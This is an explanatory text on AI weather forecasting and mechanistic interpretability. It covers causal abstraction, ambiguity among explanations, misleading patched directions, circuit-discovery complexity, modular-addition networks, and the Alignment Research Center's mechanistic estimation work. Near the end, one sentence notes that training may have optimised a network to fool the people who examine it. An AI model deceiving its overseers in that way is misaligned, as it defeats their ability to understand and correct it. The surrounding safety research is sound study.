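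These networks could forecast local records better without being able to extrapolate. A temperature that would break the record in London is ordinary in Seville, so training data from the whole world may include many similar days. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and they suggest investigating those limits with experiments like Sun's, which removed extreme events from the training data.

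### The limits of physics-based models

The equations in a physics-based weather model apply to a record-breaking day as they do to any other. But the model solves them on a grid that is too coarse for individual clouds, so it uses simplified formulas for processes such as convection. Modellers partly fit these formulas to observations, so the formulas may not work as well in conditions that nobody has observed. Theories also have limits. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, does not fully account for Mercury's orbit.

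Sometimes a model fitted to past data predicts better than one based on physics. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States, and at one place the temperature fell by 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. Messori and colleagues report a suggestion that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually move. But the AI models did not reproduce the extreme temperature drop, and high-resolution physics-based models came closer.

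Forecasters can combine AI and physics-based models. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, one group ran a regional physics-based model that took the surrounding weather from an AI forecast instead of a global physics-based forecast. This extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 to 8.5 days ahead. The AI model supplied the large-scale weather patterns, which it predicts well, and the regional model calculated how much rain they would produce.

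Most AI weather models also depend on physics indirectly. ERA5 is partly the output of a physics-based model, and another such model usually supplies the starting conditions for each forecast. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that if physics-based modelling got worse, the AI models would lose the data they rely on. This dependence matters even more for predicting the future climate, because no archive contains weather from a world with much more carbon dioxide than today's. A network could train on simulations of that world, but it would inherit any errors in their physics.

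## What counts as an explanation of a trained network?

People who study a trained neural network can get all the measurements they want, unlike scientists who study weather, genes or planets. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers know every parameter exactly, can repeat any experiment with the same result, and can set any activation to any value. Yet they usually can't explain how the network gets from its input to its output. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out.

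*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) gives the example of a simulation of the universe based on Newtonian gravity. Every step follows from known principles, but the shapes of the resulting galaxies remain hard to explain, and physicists often need simpler theories of the large-scale behaviour. An explanation of a network also has to leave out most of the detail, and the difficulty is finding out whether a given simplification is true of the network.

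### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information. For a machine that adds three numbers, the computational level covers the machine's purpose, which is to produce their sum. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding the first two and then the third. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

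Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a network's matrix multiplications, and the chips that perform them, at the implementation level, where our knowledge is essentially complete. Most of what we are missing is at the algorithmic level. Two networks can give the same answers by different algorithms, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate results also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

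### Ablation, patching and sparse autoencoders

*Ablation* means removing or neutralising an internal part of a network to see what changes. For example, a researcher might set the output of an attention head to zero, or to its average over many inputs. If the network then stops matching verbs to their subjects, the head probably contributed to that ability. If nothing changes, the head may still have contributed, because other parts sometimes compensate for its removal.

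*Activation patching* replaces some of a model's activations on one input with those from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. We run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the activations of one part of the model. We then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activations with the recorded ones. If the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part is probably important for recalling where landmarks are.

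Both methods require a choice of parts. The obvious choice is the neuron, a single position in a layer's list of activations, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with *directions*. A direction is a list of weights, one per neuron, and an input's value along it is the weighted sum of the activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a long list of directions dᵢ and rebuilds another network's activations h from a few of them at a time:

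$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here b is a fixed list of numbers, and fᵢ is the strength of direction i for the current input. Training penalises the total strength, so most of the fᵢ are zero for any one input. Researchers label a direction, for example as "legal text", by looking at the inputs for which it is strong. They still have to change the direction's strength to find out what it does in the network.

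A *circuit* is a set of parts and connections in a network that together produce some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that analysing features alone describes each set of activations in isolation, while circuits also describe how features interact across layers. The survey notes other ways to explain a network. In the 1990s, for example, researchers described small networks as machines that move between a limited number of states.

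### Causal abstraction

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it computes a + b and then adds c. We can test this by patching. We run the network on the input (1, 2, 3), for which it outputs 6, and replace the activations that supposedly hold a + b with those from the input (4, 7, 9). If the proposal is right, these activations now hold 11 instead of 3, and adding c = 3 should give an output of 14, whereas other proposals would give a different output.

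| What the replaced activations carry | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| a | 9 |
| b | 11 |
| c | 12 |
| a + b | 14 |
| b + c | 17 |
| a + b + c | 20 |

This kind of swap is called an *interchange intervention*. In general, if a′ and b′ come from the other input, the output should change by (a′ + b′) − (a + b). One swap could give the right answer by luck, so researchers try many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

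Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, generalise this test. They treat both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. To get from one to the other, we ignore some of the network's activations, sort the rest into separate groups, one for each variable in the algorithm, and translate each group's activations into a value of its variable. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if every permitted intervention satisfies

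$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

where Nᵢ is the state of the network after intervention i, τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions in the same way. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then intervene on the algorithm. An explanation has *causal faithfulness* if changing its claimed internal causes changes the output as stated, and interchange intervention accuracy is one measure of this.

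Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The researchers built a small network by hand in which four neurons compare the first pair and four others compare the second. Its outputs matched the algorithm's under all of the more than half a million permitted swaps.

When a network has learned the same task from examples, this algorithm isn't visible in its weights. The two comparisons may be spread over the same neurons. For example, two neurons might hold 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and 0.94x₂ − 0.34x₁, so that swapping either neuron alone would change both x₁ and x₂. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees separates the variables again. *Distributed alignment search* trains such a rotation until swaps along the new axes change the output as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues report that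 it found the algorithm in the trained network.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one algorithm can pass all these tests. Suppose our adding network keeps a, b and c in three separate neurons and adds them all in its last step. If we replace the values of the first two neurons with their values from another input, the output changes exactly as if the pair held a + b, so "(a + b) + c" scores 100 percent. Doing the same with the last two neurons gives "a + (b + c)" the same score, even though no neuron holds either partial sum.

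In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be computed from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

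The researchers first removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps. They then started instead with two algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be implemented. Both algorithms passed every swap, in a total of 159 places.

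Some ambiguity is to be expected, since XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise. But the ambiguity grew with network size. The median number of interpretations of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. The number fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. This offers some hope for networks that do many things, although the improvement levelled off after four functions. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

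The Rashomon effect, in which different models predict equally well, also applies to explanations of a single model. Different methods of analysis can give different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits.

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies, including that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction and control, so it doesn't matter if there are others. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities and give identical predictions. This reply is good when the explanations give the same predictions for everything people want to do with the network. But explanations that give the same predictions for every swap may give different ones for an edit that nobody has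 tried, such as removing one neuron from the adding network.

The other replies add requirements. Researchers could demand that an explanation account for the whole network and show that whatever it leaves out makes no difference. They could also test it in several independent ways. They could prefer the simplest explanation, though in these experiments simplicity did not single one out.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without interpreting either of them. Such an estimate could be useful even if each network has many valid interpretations.

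### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, which assumes that the network stores each variable linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a network might store variables nonlinearly. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if any reversible map is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs that task.

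The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for any output, each layer has some pattern of activations that would produce it. Roughly, a flexible enough map can then carry out the algorithm itself. For our adding network, the map could recover a, b and c from the activations, calculate a + b, and after a swap choose whatever pattern makes the network output the required sum. The test would succeed even if the network never computed a + b.

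The researchers then tried this with real language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm scored 100 percent on models with random parameters, which could not do the task.

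A natural response is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, their scores stayed much closer to the model's actual ability during training and were nearly perfect only at the end. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. However, small networks trained to repeat sequences do store causal variables non-linearly, and a search restricted to linear maps could miss such variables in larger models.

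Researchers can also check whether a map works on examples they didn't use to fit it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' flexible map failed on sentences with new names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. A map that works only for the names in its training data has probably memorised them, so testing on new examples is a useful safeguard against the triviality result. It doesn't protect against every false explanation, because a much simpler map can also mislead.

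### Pathways the network does not normally use

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a single direction can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the output depends only on the second. The activations are (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B. The first neuron distinguishes the inputs, but the output is zero for both because the second neuron is zero for both.

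Now we patch from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The rule for patching one direction is

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

where v · h is the value of the activations h along v. This value is 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, a difference of √2, so the patched activations are (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1. Patching from B into A lowers it to −1. The diagonal seems to carry a signal that distinguishes A from B and controls the output, but the network never uses such a signal on these inputs. If we patch the whole layer instead, the output stays at zero, which reveals the mistake.

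Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in a language model completing sentences about two people. Distributed alignment search identified a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had shown that the layer contributed very little to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that did seem to encode them, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They concluded that researchers can still patch directions but need other evidence to support a successful patch.

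Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that such directions are not necessarily illusions. A network may store a real variable along a direction that later layers only partly read, so a true explanation can include a component with no effect. They added that the directions still let people predict and control the output, but this leaves open whether the explanation describes what the network normally does.

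In *Parasite Features* (November 2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that the problem can occur without an inactive pathway. Their method joined one direction that distinguished inputs to another that steered the output, even when the two were unrelated. In one language model, they found a "feature" that made verbs plural when the subject was a woman and singular when it was a man. English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. The maps they used were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations.

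Sutter, Yao and colleagues also tested a proposal from an established benchmark for interpretability methods that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, might add numbers by carrying, as people do on paper. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column. If the model does the same, replacing that carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a two-dimensional part of the activations where such swaps usually worked. But when they removed it, the model still answered 98.8 percent of addition problems correctly, compared with 99.1 percent before. They could also join the same carry signal to directions that changed the answer by amounts other than ten.

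The ablation alone would not be conclusive, because another part of the model might have compensated. Together with the other results, it is strong evidence that the swaps created the connection rather than revealing it, though it doesn't rule out that the model carries elsewhere. The researchers also plotted how the output changed across the two dimensions. In both false cases, the direction that distinguished inputs was perpendicular to the one that steered the output, while in the genuine case, subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned. A linear map is therefore a useful restriction, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues recommend further checks of this kind before accepting an explanation.

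### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

If several circuits reproduce a behaviour, researchers might choose the smallest. To be sure of finding it by brute force, they would have to try every combination of parts. A network with 10 parts has 1,024 combinations, and one with 100 has about 10³⁰.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether any method could avoid such a search. They found that many versions of circuit discovery are computationally intractable. *Trading places*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, explains that in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Settling for an approximate answer doesn't generally help.

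These worst-case results don't show that the networks people actually train are among the hard ones, and researchers often find useful circuits with methods that don't guarantee the smallest. Researchers can also settle for a circuit from which no single part can be removed without losing the behaviour. If they start with 100 parts, they can go through them, remove any that the behaviour doesn't need, and repeat until they can't remove another. This takes at most 5,050 tests. A much smaller circuit might still exist, and going through the parts in a different order might give a different result. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes automated methods that find circuits with provable guarantees. Such guarantees can make a circuit more trustworthy, but they don't make the smallest one easy to find in every network.

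### What philosophers ask of an explanation

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024) argue that researchers should look beyond circuits for single behaviours and study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by working out how the parts are organised in the system as a whole. They illustrate this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label shows which part of the image mattered, but not why. Researchers who studied CLIP's internal parts found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict.

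This is a good example of what a mechanism adds to a record of behaviour. It less clearly supports the demand to explain the whole system, since a few neurons were enough. Kästner and Crook's stronger argument is that safety requires a wider explanation, because nobody can test a network on every possible input and an explanation of one behaviour gives little warning of failures elsewhere.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out four requirements for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, describe the causal steps from input to output, and be falsifiable. They also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, which other explanations match to varying degrees. This seems to conflict with Méloux's results, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a closer match than the swaps do. For example, in the network that keeps a, b and c in separate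 neurons, "(a + b) + c" gives the right outputs, but its intermediate value a + b doesn't closely match the activations.

The explanation that best matches every activation is the network itself, which nobody understands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want an explanation to be shorter than what it explains, as a formula for a pendulum's motion is shorter than a list of its positions. They admit that brevity is not enough, since compressing a computer file doesn't make it easier to understand. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), judges interpretability methods by a wider set of explanatory virtues, including unification, which favours an explanation that accounts for many behaviours with the same few parts. By that standard, an account of CLIP's neurons that also explained its mistakes with drawings and logos would be better than separate accounts of each. Other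 researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps them estimate a network's average behaviour without running it.

None of these criteria guarantees that a short, faithful explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms behind a network's ability to generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if the conjecture is false.

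## How large a network has been explained completely?

The best-known evidence that people can understand what a network has learned comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with more than 200,000 parameters to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113, and then worked out how it did this. They had trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered the rest correctly too.

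### Adding with waves

The network turns each number a into the waves cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets the frequency. Its attention heads and the ordinary layer after them combine the waves for a and b into waves for the sum, in line with identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

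$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{w} \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1 and the score is as high as it can be.

We can do the same with modulus 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. With frequencies k = 1 and k = 2, the scores are as follows.

| Answer c | Wave k = 1 | Wave k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
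| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

One wave would be enough to pick the right answer, but with 113 possible answers, its lead over the closest wrong answer would be about 0.0015. Nanda's network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the wave with k = 14, the closest wrong answers are eight places away from the right one and score 0.998. If all five waves have equal weight, those wrong answers total 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

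Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's parameters and activations, and the formula accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in its outputs. When they removed any of the five frequencies from the outputs, the network performed much worse. When they removed everything except those five, the loss fell by about 70 percent. For about 85 percent of the neurons in the ordinary layer, they could replace the activations with a simple formula in one frequency and hardly change the loss. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a probe could give.

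### Clocks and pizzas

Another network with the same task may use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called Nanda's method the clock, because it adds angles. They found that some transformers with a slightly different design take the points for a and b on a circle and average them. The midpoint's direction still depends on the sum, but the midpoint is closer to the centre when the two points are far apart, which weakens the signal. For each frequency the score is then roughly

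$$\big|\cos(w(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

With modulus 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. A clock with k = 1 gives that answer a score of 1 each time. A pizza gives it scores of 1, 0.62 and 0.22, so it needs other frequencies for pairs like 2 and 6. Zhong and colleagues could shift networks from one method to the other by changing their width or the strength of their attention, and some networks used both at once.

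Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, the idea of adding with waves carries over between networks, but researchers still have to check the details of each network.

### Proving that a network is accurate

When an explanation accounts for 95 percent of the variation in a network's outputs, it isn't clear what the other 5 percent would take to explain. Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some percentage. A good explanation should give a short proof that guarantees a high percentage.

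Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that had learned to find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding. But each of these networks used one attention head that gave most weight to the largest number and copied it to the output. A proof can therefore group the inputs, for example by their largest number and its nearest competitor, and check only the worst case in each group. For some proofs, the work grew with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64, instead of its fourth power. Across 102 proof strategies, they found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

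The shortest proofs guaranteed a much lower accuracy than the networks actually had. A network's weights differ from any simple explanation by many small errors, and a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign. A hundred errors of 0.01 could add up to 1, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1.

The same approach exposed a gap in the explanation of modular addition. Researchers knew what the ordinary layer computed, but they had fitted formulas to its neurons rather than deriving the result from the weights. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) filled this gap for networks that use the pizza method. They showed that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve.

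### Estimates without certainty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, equates an explanation of a network with a *mechanistic estimate*. This is an estimate of the network's average behaviour, such as its loss, computed from its weights and structure without running it on sampled inputs. ARC doesn't require a proof, so the estimate can assume that small errors are independent and mostly cancel, unless there is a known reason why they don't.

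The obvious alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling is hard to beat for ordinary behaviour but almost useless for very rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the estimates.

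ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling for the same computation. More exactly, for every network design M there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the parameters there is an explanation π, whose length is at most proportional to the number of parameters. Given π, the estimator takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network, for any ε, and its error satisfies

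$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from 1/ε² random samples. The input has two parts, x and c. The estimator has to average over x for a randomly chosen c, because otherwise π could contain the answer.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, which ARC has not formally defined. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20 binary digits as input, and we have a rough argument that its average output is 0. We run it on 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information must give 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001.

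That seems perverse because the sampler is probably right, but ARC claims that if the network does always output 1, there is a short structural reason, which the estimator should receive as part of π. The principle therefore rests on the conjecture that such reasons exist, but it doesn't require people to understand them. ARC expects that π could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, whereas the philosophers Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that are shorter than what they explain.

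ARC has a stricter standard for full understanding, which it calls *surprise accounting*. If an explanation relies on a check that had a one in two chance of succeeding, that adds one bit of surprise. A check with a one in 2,048 chance adds 11 bits. ARC also counts any surprise that remains in the network's performance after the explanation. It considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the parameters during training.

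### AlgZoo

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest one the center's researchers say they "more-or-less fully understand" has 32 parameters. They put a lot of work into one with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

The simplest of ARC's worked examples has ten parameters. The network reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, one after the other, and must give the position of the second largest, which here is just the smaller one. It has two neurons, which it updates after each number. ARC's analysis showed how to build a perfect version by hand, in which the neurons end up holding

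$$\max(0,\;x_1-x_0)\quad\text{and}\quad\max(0,\;x_0-x_1)$$

The score for x₀ is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the score for x₁ is the negative of that. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The scores are then 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the 3.

The trained network makes occasional errors. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six wedges of the plane contains the point (x₀, x₁). In four of the wedges, the network is always right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, which contain the line x₀ = x₁, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. This tilts the network's dividing line by about 1/4,096 radian in each wedge, so the wrong answers cover a total angle of about 1/2,048 radian out of the full circle's 2π. The predicted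 error rate is therefore about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this closely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

| Check | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|
| Signs of all ten parameters and sizes of four | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of coefficients, in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks training plausibly took about 40 bits of optimisation, mostly to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC therefore regards the network as fully understood, although this comparison is partly a matter of judgement.

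Checking every region in this way doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The network with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks it needed. Their estimate roughly matched the one from sampling, but they are less sure that they understand this network fully.

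The network with 432 parameters takes ten numbers as input, has 16 neurons and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. Several of them involve the largest number so far with one input left out. This helps to find the second-largest number, because leaving out an input lowers the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that nobody has explained, and the approximations are less accurate for the more complex neurons. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling can.

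The modular addition network has about 500 times as many parameters as this one, but its task has a neat mathematical structure, and its explanation met a looser standard. People have explained a network with more than 200,000 parameters if it is enough to identify the algorithm and confirm it with ablations. Under the stricter standard, where the explanation must account for the network's performance to the last few bits, the largest network that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters. Both networks are tiny compared with GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

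### Networks that nobody has trained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had more success with networks whose weights are random. The task in its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) is to estimate the average output of a network of ordinary layers, without attention, when the inputs are normally distributed.

The average output of a single neuron can be calculated without running it. Suppose the neuron computes max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum is then also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 340,000 runs to reach a standard error of 0.001.

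Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow exact bell curves. But each neuron in a wide layer adds up many small contributions, so its sum nearly follows a bell curve. ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, starts with this approximation and carries corrections from layer to layer as statistics called cumulants. The first two kinds are means and covariances, and the third measures lopsidedness, including patterns that involve three neurons at once.

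For a given accuracy and depth, sampling time grows with the square of the width n, while the time for ARC's best method grows in proportion to n. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's methods beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much arithmetic as N samples would take, they sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare events, with a chance of 1/(100N), to within 30 percent. They often ran slower than sampling, though, because the researchers hadn't optimised the code for the hardware.

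These methods get worse as networks get deeper. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better ones. The first round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One contestant, jamesrahenry, found in *Predicting a network without running* that formulas beat sampling up to a depth of about 24 layers at width 64 and more than 48 at width 1,024.

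For the next round, the organisers chose networks of 1,024 neurons and 16 layers to make methods like ARC's more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reported that estimates from the weights were about 200 times better than sampling on the contest's score, which combines error and computation. The two rounds suggest that ARC's approach works well for wide, fairly shallow random networks but has no general advantage yet.

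Some of these estimates also contain fitted numbers. In the first prize round, two teams found by trial that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times better, but nobody could derive the constant. 504aldo disclosed using 16 constants fitted to eight of the public networks. The estimates are still computed from the weights, but part of the method is a fitted model.

### Why training makes estimation harder

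In a random network, the simplest statistics usually matter most, but training can make the output depend on much subtler patterns. Suppose three neurons each have the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a fourth computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 if all three are +1 and 0 otherwise. If the three neurons are independent, the average output is 1/8. Now suppose training makes their product always +1. Only four combinations are left, and the average output is 1/4. The means and covariances of the three neurons are the same in both cases, so an estimator that tracked only those would give the same estimate for both.

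A method that also tracks triples would detect the difference. But the network could have the same kind of dependence among ten neurons, and then any nine of them would look independent. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10²⁴ ordered choices of ten neurons, counting repeats, and no estimator could check them all. ARC hopes to give its estimator advice about which patterns to track, and to update that advice after every training step. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the advice to the inductive step.

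Nobody has made that step work for networks in general. By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers problems with no learned parameters, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models".

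In December 2026, ARC also gave up a stronger version of its conjecture, which held that mechanistic estimates can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved it with a counterexample. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which claims only that mechanistic estimates can do as well as sampling.

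### Objections to the programme

Some researchers doubt that complete explanations are worth pursuing. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which announced that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate safety problems. ARC, which released AlgZoo partly in response to that debate, argues that the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous networks and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so anyone who hopes to explain those models completely should be able to explain AlgZoo's networks first.

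David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for 15 months, has made the most detailed criticism of its approach. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains why he became sceptical. He later wrote that either the research direction was unsound or he had failed to understand its basics after more than a year. One of his objections is that a language model learns many facts that have no deeper explanation within the model, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A search for structural reasons could waste effort on such facts, or fail to separate them from behaviour that does need explaining.

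ARC's blog points readers to Matolcsi's posts, and ARC researcher Michael Winer addresses the problem of real data in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Winer would learn facts about the world from samples and apply the mechanistic standard only to the network. Training has optimised the network to look good to people, and may have optimised it to fool them, but the natural world has not been optimised in this way. This division is reasonable for facts about presidents, but it works less well when other AI systems produce much of the data. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on concrete versions of the real-data problem.

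Cryptography provides another reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, researchers could not feasibly explain the network by studying them. Winer proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. That may avoid the problem, but only if researchers can recognise the structure when it appears.

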